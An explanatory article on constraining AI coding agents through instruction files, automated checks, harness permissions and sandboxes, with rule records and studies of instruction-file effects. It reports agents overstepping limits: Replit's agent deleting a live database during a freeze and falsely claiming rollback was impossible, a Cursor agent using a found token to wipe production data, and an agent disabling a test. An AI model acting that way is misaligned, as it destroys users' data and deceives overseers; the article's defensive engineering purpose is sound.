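# Constraining AI coding agents: written rules, automated checks and hard blocks, and how to maintain them

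## How a coding agent works and where a rule can act on it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the developer could run from the command line. This makes it useful, but one badly chosen command can overwrite a database, publish unfinished code or expose a password. Teams therefore constrain their agents at three enforcement levels, which differ in how strongly they bind. Written guidance is text for the model to read, usually in an instruction file in the repository such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. An automated check is a program that examines the agent's work and reports faults. A hard block prevents an action regardless of what text the model generates.

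### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot run code, install a package or keep a record from one session to the next. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) derives the rest of the agent from these limits. The harness is the software that makes up for them. It feeds the model text, carries out the model's requests and can refuse them. Trivedy, who writes for LangChain, a maker of software for building agents, counts everything except the model as harness, including prompts and configuration files.

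Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses and divided each into the same seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, context management, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and extensions. The harnesses vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool for running shell commands. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. Claude Code has 43 tools and a full permission system. Software testers also use "harness" to mean an evaluation harness, which runs a finished agent against a set of test tasks.

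### One step of the loop

In a worked example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Before the model receives that request, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text given to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex did this in January 2026. The harness sent a list of items, most of them messages with a role that determined their priority. The roles, from highest priority to lowest, were system, developer, user and assistant. Ahead of the request in the list, the harness placed a description of the file and network permissions, any instructions from the developer's configuration, "user instructions" gathered from several sources, and the current directory. It also sent a definition of each tool the model could call.

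The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to the harness. In Bolin's example, the tool call names the `shell` tool and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The tool call is data and has no effect on the machine until the harness acts on it.

Next the harness permits or refuses the call. *The Important Files of Claude Code*, a University of Maryland lecture from autumn 2026, traces an attempt to run `git push origin main`, which would send the agent's work to the team's shared repository. Claude Code compares the command with the project's list of forbidden patterns, finds a match and refuses. If the command had matched the list of permitted patterns instead, it would have run without a prompt. By default, a command that matches neither list goes to a person for approval.

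That default is changing. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. According to Anthropic's autumn 2026 documentation, this is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283. The harness reliably enforces the classifier's verdicts, but these can differ between similar commands because a model makes them, whereas an explicit pattern gives the same result every time.

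Finally the harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again. After a refusal, a rejection message takes the place of the result, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, as Anthropic describes. In the example with `auth.ts`, the agent goes round the loop four times: it runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and then writes a reply without a tool call, which ends the loop. (Anthropic calls each of these rounds a turn, while Bolin uses "turn" for the whole passage from request to reply, so limits and statistics quoted in turns are not comparable between vendors.)

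### The context window and compaction

The context grows as the agent works, because each command's output and each file it reads stays in the text that the harness sends on the next round. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The context window limits this growth. Bolin defines it as the maximum number of tokens (the small units into which software splits text for the model) that one query can use, including both input and output. Quality can suffer well before the context reaches that limit. Trivedy calls the tendency of models to reason worse as the window fills "context rot".

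When the window is nearly full, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with a summary, which can leave out rules. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises developers to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the harness inserts again on every request. Codex compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Part of the result is encrypted, so a developer cannot read it to check whether a particular instruction is still there.

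Developers can add a section to CLAUDE.md that lists what a compaction summary should preserve, but that section has the same weaknesses as any other written guidance. Compaction doesn't affect hooks, because a hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, outside the context window.

### Where a rule can act

A rule can act on the text the model reads. Rules usually go in instruction files, but tool descriptions and the output of earlier commands also enter the context and influence what the model does next. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of an OpenAI team whose agents wrote an entire product, reports that the team wrote the error messages of its linters (programs that scan code for forbidden patterns) as repair instructions. When code failed a check, the error message told the agent how to fix it.

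The harness's last chance to prevent an action is just before the tool call runs. *Skill Issue* (Kyle, 2026) describes a hook used at HumanLayer, a company that works with coding agents. The hook refuses any shell command that would run a database migration and returns an instruction to ask the user to run it. The refusal stops the command, and the instruction makes the agent more likely to take a sensible next step.

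After an edit, a rule can only correct or report. The Maryland lecture describes a hook that reformats each Python file as soon as the agent changes it, regardless of how the model formatted it. HumanLayer runs a hook when the agent is about to finish, which checks the code for type errors and makes the agent keep working if it finds any. Acting after the edit is acceptable in these cases because file edits are easy to undo. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before changing it. Rules for actions on remote databases or deployments have to act beforehand because, as Anthropic notes, the saved copies can't reverse those actions.

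Automated checks can also run when a change is committed (recorded in the repository's history) or merged (added to the shared code). They apply to every change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Lopopolo's team used linters and structural tests to enforce which parts of the program could depend on which others. But it kept few checks that could hold up a merge, because its agents could fix mistakes easily and waiting would waste a lot of time. Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible in a project with a slower flow of changes. A check on a commit examines the finished change, not the commands that led to it, so it would miss the deletion of a remote table.

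The operating system can apply a rule below the harness, using a sandbox to limit which files and network addresses the agent's processes can reach. When the harness permits `npm test`, it approves a short command without checking everything the test code will do, but a sandbox restricts that code as it runs. A sandbox may not cover every tool, however. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox applied only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers, connected through the Model Context Protocol standard, had to supply their own protection.

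### The three enforcement levels

| Enforcement level | Who applies the rule | Can the model disregard it? | What it costs when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | The model, as it generates text | Yes | Context space in every session, and work that goes in the wrong direction; the repair is to edit a line |
| Automated check | A hook, a linter or a test on the build server | It can leave the reported fault in place, unless a later step requires a pass | Extra rounds of the loop, and changes to code that was already correct |
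| Hard block | The harness or the operating system | No, for an action the block covers; another route may remain open | A false block: an acceptable action does not happen, and a person may have to step in |

Rules that act at the same place can belong to different levels. A hook that runs before a tool call can issue a warning or refuse the call. A test on the build server is advisory until someone configures the repository to reject changes that fail it. How firm an automated check is also depends on how well it is protected, because an agent that can edit the repository may be able to edit the test.

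Teams often apply one rule in several places. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes an agent that submitted a change with a commented-out test, and he merged the change by accident. His remedy combines a line in AGENTS.md that forbids commenting out tests, a script that searches each commit for the strings `.skip(` and `xit(`, and a second agent that reviews changes and rejects any that comment out a test. The script catches those two strings every time, but they mark tests disabled through the test framework, so it can miss a test that is commented out. The line in AGENTS.md covers everything Osmani wants to prevent, but it depends on the model following it.

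### Changing the odds and deciding the outcome

Guidance differs from a block because of how a model produces a tool call. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on everything in the context, and the software samples from those probabilities. Adding a sentence to an instruction file changes the context and therefore the probabilities. This can make a forbidden command rare, but it can't guarantee that the command will never appear.

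A small chance of breaking a rule in one session becomes a large chance over many. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with the rule in its context still attempts a forbidden push in one session out of a hundred. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 sessions and 87% after 200. This failure rate is trivial for a rule about naming variables but far too high for one about deleting customer data.

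A deny rule is a setting that makes the harness refuse every tool call matching a pattern. It does not change how likely the model is to request such a call the first time, but if the harness applies the rule correctly, no matching call ever runs. However, the pattern may miss a script that pushes code under another name, or it may match a harmless push to a test repository and cause a false block.

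The Maryland lecture summarizes the contrast as "Advice vs. law". It describes an instruction in CLAUDE.md as "a polite request the model almost always honors" and compares a deny rule to physics. "Almost always" is an estimate by the teacher that isn't based on measurement, and the comparison with physics holds only for calls that match the rule's pattern.

### Where the practice and its name came from

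Instruction files came first, and hooks and finer permission settings followed at different times in different tools. Codex followed this order. Lopopolo's team began its repository in August 2025 with an AGENTS.md file that Codex had written. In March 2026 Kyle still regretted that Codex had no equivalent of Claude Code's hooks. By July, Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word, and they observed a wider move of behavioural rules from prompts into configuration.

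The name "harness engineering" dates from early 2026, and sources disagree about who coined it. Software Improvement Group's *What is harness engineering?* (2026) credits Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the Ghostty terminal, while Kyle and Osmani both credit Trivedy. Barbaste and colleagues credit a vendor's blog post in their introduction and Hashimoto a few pages later. The dates favour Hashimoto, who used the phrase in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026) on 5 February, six days before Lopopolo's post used it in its title and about a month before Trivedy's essay on the anatomy of a harness. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, called the term two weeks old on 17 February. She suggested that OpenAI had taken the title of Lopopolo's post from Hashimoto, since the word "harness" appears only once in the post's body. Someone may still have used the phrase earlier, and Hashimoto allowed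 that another term might already exist.

Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase having two meanings. Trivedy uses it for the design of everything around the model. Hashimoto uses it more narrowly, for the habit of changing the instructions or building a tool whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that the agent does not make it again. He says that each line of Ghostty's AGENTS.md responds to a particular bad behaviour, and that the file has almost completely stopped these behaviours, though he gives no counts.

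## Recording the failure behind a rule

Hashimoto's habit of answering each agent mistake with a lasting fix depends on knowing what went wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer data and someone adds "never delete tables" to AGENTS.md. Deleting a table may have been the right step, but the agent may have been connected to the wrong database. The new rule would then hinder useful work without fixing the real fault. A rule record is a short entry that helps prevent this by stating why a rule exists, who owns it and what would justify removing it.

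### From incident to rule

Before writing a rule, a team should reproduce the failure, find its cause, and ask whether changing the code, credentials or environment would remove that cause. If some risk remains, the team should write the narrowest rule that would have prevented the damage.

A case from July 2025 shows why the order matters. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, puts the loss at 1,206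 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and says the agent kept changing code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the app was a demonstration, but the data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

To reproduce a failure like this, a team sets up a disposable copy of the project with invented data, gives the agent the same instructions and logs the commands it requests. SaaStr mentions that the agent had just received empty results from its database queries, so the copy should return empty results too. One run is not enough, because the model samples its output and may act differently each time. Even if ten runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (from (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05). If the failure doesn't recur,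 the team can still work from the original logs, but should note in the record that nobody reproduced it.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model generates such an account after the event, as it generates any other text, and the account may not match the process that led to the command. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back. SaaStr recovered the data, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature. The log of tool calls, the permissions in force and the credentials the agent could use are better evidence.

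The permissions mattered most in this case. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, the live version that customers use. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue and admits that it never expected production to share a database with previews and testing. The model's destructive command and a freeze that existed only as text also contributed. A team can weigh such causes by asking whether changing each one would have prevented the damage. Eleven warnings had failed to stop the code changes, so a twelfth would probably not have protected the data. With a separate development database, the same command would have deleted test records instead.

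Replit chose this remedy. In a post of 20 July 2025, which NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. He also mentioned one-click restoration from backups, promised a planning mode in which the agent can only chat, and offered Lemkin a refund and an investigation. By July 2026, Replit's documentation page *Development and production* stated that each published app gets its own production database.

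The separation leaves some risks. According to the same documentation, publishing an app applies changes to tables and columns from the development database to the production one, so a mistake in that structure may still reach live data. SaaStr also considers the code freeze unsolved, since a planning mode lets the user talk to the agent safely but does not stop changes in the normal mode.

Credentials played a similar part in April 2026, when a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. The backups were deleted too, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page reports that the agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the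 hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's API. The API deleted the data immediately, although Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. A rule in PocketOS's instruction file would not have removed the token from the disk. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

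### A filled-in rule record

After Replit's change, a team in SaaStr's position would still need to keep the two databases apart, because a developer might later copy a production password into the agent's environment. A rule about which database the agent can write to covers the damage that occurred and leaves the agent free to work on test data. "Be careful with the database" would be too vague to test. "Never run `DROP` or `DELETE`" would block routine clean-up of test data and miss a script that empties a table by other means.

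The example below is a record such a team might have written. The incident is real, but the date of the rule, the owner and the test are invented. The record links to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, files under incident 1152.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 21 July 2025, three days after Lemkin made the incident public |
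| Incident | The Register's report, incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database, plus the team's own log of the session |
| Cause | The agent's development session could write to the database that held live data. The freeze was an instruction and did not limit that access. |
| Change already made | Separate development and production databases |
| Rule text | "Agent sessions have no credentials that can write to the production database. A person applies changes there." |
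| Enforcement level | Hard block, through database permissions |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the database, by name |
| Test | From an agent session, try to add a row to an empty table kept in production for this purpose. The database must refuse. Repeat after every change to credentials. |
| Removal condition | The app is retired, or it no longer holds data that the team could not recreate. A newer model is not sufficient. |

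The rule needs a hard block because the possible loss is too great to rely on the model to follow instructions. The test attempts a harmless version of the forbidden action, so it does no damage if the block fails. It also checks the permissions directly. If an agent were asked to delete live data and declined, that would show only how the model behaved that day, not whether the database would have stopped the deletion.

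The removal condition is easier to write at the start than to reconstruct a year later, when the people who remember the incident may have left. Each record should cover one failure. The code changes during Lemkin's freeze need their own entry, because separate databases would not have prevented them and the team might later relax one rule but keep the other.

### Traceability and its exceptions

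Hashimoto traces each line of Ghostty's AGENTS.md to a bad agent behaviour. He relies on a written line alone for simple mistakes, such as repeatedly running the wrong command. His other fixes are programs, such as a script that runs a selection of the tests, and he usually adds a line to AGENTS.md to tell the agent about them. His experience comes mostly from his own work, with one agent running at a time.

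Osmani wants every line of an instruction file to trace back to a particular failure, partly because each new line draws some of the model's attention away from the others. He also argues that a team cannot download the right harness, because it depends on what has gone wrong in that team's code. Recording the original failure also provides a ready-made test and lets later readers judge whether the cause still exists. However, a team can only record the failures it notices, and it may not notice when an agent introduces a subtle security hole.

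The main objection is that some harms are too serious to wait for. If an agent could permanently erase customer data, the first failure might end the business, and a block added afterwards would be of little use. A preventive block is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of the failure over some period, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of the block over the same period, including false blocks. A 1% chance of a $500,000 loss therefore justifies a block that costs less than $5,000. Failures in the team's own repository help to estimate *p*, and so do failures elsewhere. After July 2025, any team whose agent shared a database with its customers had good reason to add a block before suffering a loss itself.

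Rules that enforce legal duties also can't wait for a failure. A law that limits who may see customer records applies from the first day, whether or not an agent has ever opened one. Osmani writes that teams should add constraints only after a real failure, but later in the same essay he also accepts rules that come from "a hard external constraint". He doesn't define the phrase, which most naturally covers laws, contracts and licences, and fits irreversible harm less well. Yet his list of commands for a hook to block includes `DROP TABLE` and `git push --force`, and he doesn't tie either to a failure in his projects, so he seems to accept some preventive rules in practice.

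The objection therefore rules out the strict version of the principle, but a weaker version is still useful. Every rule needs a recorded reason, which can be the team's own failure, an incident at another organisation or a legal provision. Preventive rules need some limit, because disasters are easy to imagine. It is reasonable to require the record to name both the loss and how the agent could cause it, such as by using a token stored on disk. Waiting for the first mistake does almost no harm when the rule is a naming convention and a violation takes a minute to fix.

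### Deciding whether a new instruction is needed

Even a real failure may not justify another line of text. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions*, a guide last updated in April 2026 by an open-source machine-learning project, tells contributors to leave a new instruction out if any of these conditions holds:

- Agents already behave correctly without it, which the contributor should check with a prompt first.
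- It responds to a one-off incident. A fix in code, such as a linter rule or a test, is preferable.
- It contains fixed file paths, which go out of date. An instruction to search for the file lasts longer.
- It repeats the documentation of another tool, which the file could link to.
- It contradicts an existing rule, in which case the contributor should merge the two.
- Another guide in the project already covers it.

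An instruction that passes then goes through a checklist. Contributors confirm that it is in the right file, that they have removed or merged something to make room for it, and that an agent follows it. The project keeps AGENTS.md under 200 lines and each specialised guide under 300. When a file grows past its limit, contributors must split or prune it, and may not squeeze the wording to fit.

Osmani's test for a rule is whether something went wrong in the past, while verl-omni's is whether an agent would go wrong now without it. An old failure can pass the first test and fail the second, for instance when a newer model no longer makes the mistake. Conversely, an unusual project convention would qualify under verl-omni's test before any agent had broken it. The guide also warns against "reactive accumulation", which is adding a rule for each incident and never pruning. Osmani's habit could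 easily lead to this if a team followed only the part about adding rules.

The two approaches work well together if a team records each failure and then uses verl-omni's questions to decide whether to add an instruction. The guide permits references to past code changes in specialised guides but discourages them in AGENTS.md, which the harness loads on every request. Rule records can likewise go in a separate file, where they take up no context unless needed. verl-omni adapted its criteria from a related project, verl, which had adapted them from vLLM. This shows that several projects find them useful, but the guide reports no measurement of their effect.

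### Where rules come from in practice

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how developers write and change such rules. They searched GitHub for projects built with five code editors designed around AI, including Cursor and Windsurf, and kept 83 whose descriptions said that AI had done the development. They extracted 7,310 rules from 325 rule files. They also surveyed developers who had edited rule files. Their invitations reached 2,140 addresses and produced 99 usable responses (under 5%).

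The survey suggests that many rules do not begin with a failure. When Cai and colleagues asked people how they create rule files, allowing more than one answer, 71.72% said they have an AI generate the rules and then refine them, and 48.48% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. The files also differ from what developers say they value. Respondents rated rules about system architecture the most important type, at 4.25 out of 5, but these make up only 2.67% of the rules in the repositories. Workflow conventions are the largest group, at 9.29%, but respondents rated them among the least important.

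The researchers then followed the files through their history to October 2025 and found 1,540 changes to individual rules, leaving out trivial edits. For 504 of these, three language models all agreed that the evidence made the reason clear. A researcher then sorted the 504 by reason:

| Reason for the change | Changes | Share of 504 | Changes that added a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion to new parts of the project or new editor features | 147 | 29.17% | 122 |
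| Background knowledge the model lacked | 134 | 26.59% | 113 |
| Keeping rules in step with changed code | 93 | 18.45% | 29 |
| Clearer wording | 89 | 17.66% | 32 |
| Correction of an AI error | 32 | 6.35% | 22 |
| Pruning of obsolete or redundant rules | 9 | 1.79% | 0 |

Correction accounts for only 6.35% of these changes, yet 77.78% of survey respondents named it as a trigger for editing their rules. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to negativity bias, meaning that people remember the frustration of an AI error better than the routine work of describing a new module. This may be part of the answer, but the first percentage counts changes and the second counts people. A developer who made one correction and twenty other edits could truthfully select "correction" in the survey, though only one of their 21 edits would count as a correction in the repository data. The respondents were also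 not sampled from the developers of the 83 projects.

The way the 504 changes were selected probably widened the gap. The models classified a reason as clear when the rule's text matched a file that changed in the same commit, or when the commit message described the change. A new rule about a new folder easily passes this test, while a line added after a bad session with the message "update rules" does not. So 6.35% is the share of corrections among well-documented changes, and the share among all 1,540 could be considerably higher.

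Of the 32 corrections, 22 (68.75%) added a rule, seven modified one and three deleted one. Cai and colleagues conclude that developers add prohibitions to their files and seldom rework the old text. The finding fits verl-omni's warning about accumulation, but it partly results from how the researchers defined a correction. They counted any change that introduced a negative constraint such as "do NOT", and such a change will often be an addition.

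Developers remove rules more often than the nine pruning changes suggest, because the selection affects this count too. The models were instructed to penalise deletions without an explanation. Deletions make up 296 of the full 1,540 changes (19%), but only 26 of the 504 (5%). Developers also frequently leave no clear reason for removing a rule. They seldom changed rules about security practices, for example, but about 13 of the 21 changes were deletions. Without a record, a later maintainer cannot tell whether a team dropped such a rule because a scanner had replaced it or because it was in the way.

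### Why the rise in compliance does not prove that rules work

Cai and colleagues also examined whether projects followed a rule more closely after someone added or modified it. They took up to five commits on either side of each change and had a language model judge whether each commit complied with the updated rule, excluding commits to which the rule did not apply. Across 160 rules, average compliance rose from 49.14% before the change to 72.13% after it, a statistically significant increase. Compliance peaked at 76.03% in the commit that changed the rule and fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits afterwards.

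A significant difference in compliance before and after a rule is added can have another cause. Suppose a developer moves all the tests into a new folder and, in the same commit, adds the rule "put tests in this folder". Earlier commits fail the rule because the folder did not exist, and later ones pass because it does. Compliance jumps even if no agent reads the rule. The 93 changes that updated rules to match the code show that teams often edit rules to reflect decisions they have already made. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have adjusted the code by hand in or around the same commit as the rule, and say that their analysis examines trends and does not establish causation.

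Timing can also mislead if teams tend to write a rule after an unusually bad run of commits. The next commits will probably look better even if the rule has no effect, because bad runs end on their own. The study has no comparison group of similar projects that had the same problem and wrote no rule, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The later decline is equally hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues suggest that compliance falls because rules go out of date and a longer context weakens the model's attention to them. But if developers tidied the code by hand when they changed the rule, compliance would also peak in that commit and then fall. Each point on the curve may also cover a different set of rules, since a given commit is relevant to only some of them.

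The 160 rules are not typical of the whole collection either, because the researchers kept only rules that a simple script could check, such as those about folder structure or package versions. Even among these, compliance with rules on managing dependencies (the outside packages a program uses) rose from 33.33% to 98.15%, while compliance with rules on project documentation rose only from 33.75% to 40%. To isolate a rule's effect, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks many times, with and without the rule, and compare the results.

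## Writing the rule in an instruction file

When a recorded failure calls for written guidance, the team has to decide how to word it and where to put it. The location determines when the harness loads the guidance and whether it reloads it after compaction.

### How the text reaches the model

According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, Claude Code starts by loading the CLAUDE.md files in the directory where the developer launches it and every directory above. It joins them, with the nearest file last, and sends them as a user message after the system prompt. It loads a CLAUDE.md file in a subdirectory only when it works on another file there.

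Teams can also put rules in separate files under `.claude/rules/`. A rule file that begins with a list of path patterns loads only when the agent works on a file that matches one of them. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a rule about validating input that loads only for API code. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts for one procedure, such as a release checklist. Its full text loads only when the developer or the model invokes it.

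| Type of instruction | When Claude Code loads it | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md at the project root | At launch | Claude Code reads it from disk again and restores it |
| Rule file without path patterns | At launch | Claude Code restores it |
| CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory | When the agent reads, writes or edits another file in that subdirectory | It drops out until the agent next works there |
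| Rule file with path patterns | When the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file | It drops out until the next match |
| Skill | Name and description at launch, full text when invoked | Claude Code restores invoked skills up to a shared size limit, dropping the oldest first |

Path-scoped rules are lost at compaction because they are in the message history with the file that triggered them. Suppose a team scopes the rule "never edit an old migration" to its folder of database migrations. If, after a compaction, the agent runs a shell command that rewrites those files without opening one first, the rule may be missing. For rules that must persist, Anthropic recommends removing the path pattern or moving the text to the root file. A scoped rule can also load too late. If the agent creates a migration without opening an existing one, it has already written the new file's text by the time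 its tool call triggers the rule.

Codex reads its instructions once, when a run starts. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads a global file and then at most one file per directory, from the project root down to the directory where the developer started it. A session started at the root therefore doesn't automatically load the rules in `services/payments/AGENTS.md`, whereas Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in that directory once the agent opens a file there. Codex also stops adding files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Because it starts from the root, the most specific instructions are the first to be left out. Skills work much as they do in Claude Code, with only the name and description loaded at first, according to OpenAI's *Customization*.

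OpenAI's page on AGENTS.md recommends checking a set-up by asking Codex to summarize its current instructions. The page does not cover compaction, but a team could repeat this check after a compaction and compare the summary with the file.

Even a shared file may not reach everyone. Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly since version 2.1.277, but by default it does so only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above. A private CLAUDE.local.md also prevents this, so if a developer adds one for personal notes, Claude Code stops loading the team's AGENTS.md for them. The `/context` command lists the files that loaded at launch.

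### Rewriting a vague rule

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, reproduce a rule that a developer added to a real project under a heading that began with "CRITICAL":

> Write tests for every change. Run tests before committing.

For a project with a slow test suite, a more specific version might be:

> When you change what the code in `src/` does, add or update a test, and run that test file with `pytest` before you commit. Leave the full suite to the build server, because it takes more than 20 minutes.

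The rule now applies only when a change alters the behaviour of the code in `src/`. The old wording, "every change", included correcting a typo in a comment, where a new test would be pointless. The narrower trigger also lets the team scope the rule to one folder.

The new action specifies the command and limits how many tests to run. With the original, the model has to find the test command and choose between running one test and all of them. A reviewer can also search the session log for `pytest` to see whether the agent complied. Anthropic advises developers to make instructions "concrete enough to verify", but it publishes no measurements to support this.

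Giving the reason for skipping the full suite may help the model handle a case that the rule doesn't mention, such as another slow command. Maintainers can also use the reason to tell when the rule is out of date. For example, if someone cuts the suite to one minute, they can delete the second sentence. In CLAUDE.md, a developer can link to the full rule record in an HTML comment, which Claude Code strips out before loading the file.

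The 20-minute figure comes from opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md warns about its slow tests. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code on opshin tasks with and without that file. On average, the agent ran the full test suite 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with it in the system prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look the file up on demand. Average session time fell from 2,689 seconds to between 2,030 and 2,070. This exploratory analysis covered only five tasks, and the effect was not statistically significant. Codex showed no such saving. Still, without such a warning, an agent would have to lose 20 minutes to learn that the tests are slow.

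### What real files contain and how they grow

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories that had at least five GitHub stars and code contributed by AI agents. They looked in each root directory for CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and copilot-instructions.md, the equivalent file for GitHub Copilot. The median length was 485 words for CLAUDE.md, 335.5 for AGENTS.md and 535 for copilot-instructions.md. The study appeared in November 2025, before Claude Code could read AGENTS.md directly, so it is best treated as a historical baseline.

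To find out what the files contained, two researchers independently sorted a sample of 332 into 16 types of content, and a third settled their disagreements. A file could belong to several types:

| Content | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
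| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues interpret the low figures for security and performance as a lack of guardrails. But they did not examine permissions or automated scans, which a project may use to enforce security even if its instruction file has no security section.

Between 59% and 67% of instruction files, depending on the tool, were changed after the commit that created them. The median gap between commits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex files and three days for Copilot files. A typical commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. In a random sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 deleted some (a commit could do more than one). Files can therefore grow long without anyone intending it. Anthropic describes the same pattern in shared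 repositories, where every team appends its own instructions and nobody deletes any. It recommends giving the file an owner and reviewing changes to it like changes to code.

### Whether having a file helps

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether these files help agents complete tasks. They built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted each task once without a file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file it had generated using its vendor's recommended command. They also compared generated files with no file on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two OpenAI models, and Qwen Code with an open model. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all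 the tests.

On the 138 tasks, the average success rate across the four combinations of agent and model was 59.6% without a file, 57.8% with a generated file and 62.0% with the developers' file. Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with having none. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038), but that difference would not be significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons that Gloaguen and colleagues made.

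The increase in cost is clearer. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark. Gloaguen and colleagues report a maximum increase of 19% for developer-written files, but this appears to be the average, since their figures show costs rising by about 42% for GPT-5.2.

Generated files probably do little because they repeat what the repository already contains. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than files written by developers. Overviews of the codebase did not help agents find the relevant files in fewer steps. Agents followed instructions about tools and testing, and the extra work accounts for much of the added cost.

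Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured speed in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding* and found a more favourable result. They had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%) and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. They did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 tasks only to confirm that Codex had produced a substantial change of the right kind, so some of the saving could come from less thorough work.

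Several differences in design could explain the conflicting results:

- Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, while the original solutions in Gloaguen and colleagues' benchmark averaged 119 lines and ran to 1,973. Reading a file may save proportionally more time on a short task.
- Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a project description. Gloaguen and colleagues included files as short as 24 words.
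- A bill includes input tokens as well as output tokens. In Lulla and colleagues' runs, median total tokens rose by 1.3% even though output fell, so a faster session need not be much cheaper.

Khatri also suggests that the results differ because one study used Codex and the other used Claude agents. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and found that its costs rose.

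Khatri's own experiment, published in July 2026, is a newer replication. It compared three conditions, with three attempts per task in each: no file, the full file in the prompt, and reference pages that the agent could consult. In that order, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts, and Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The differences are small, but the study had only 17 tasks (15 for Claude Code) from three repositories. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true effect of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, so it adds little evidence against a modest benefit.

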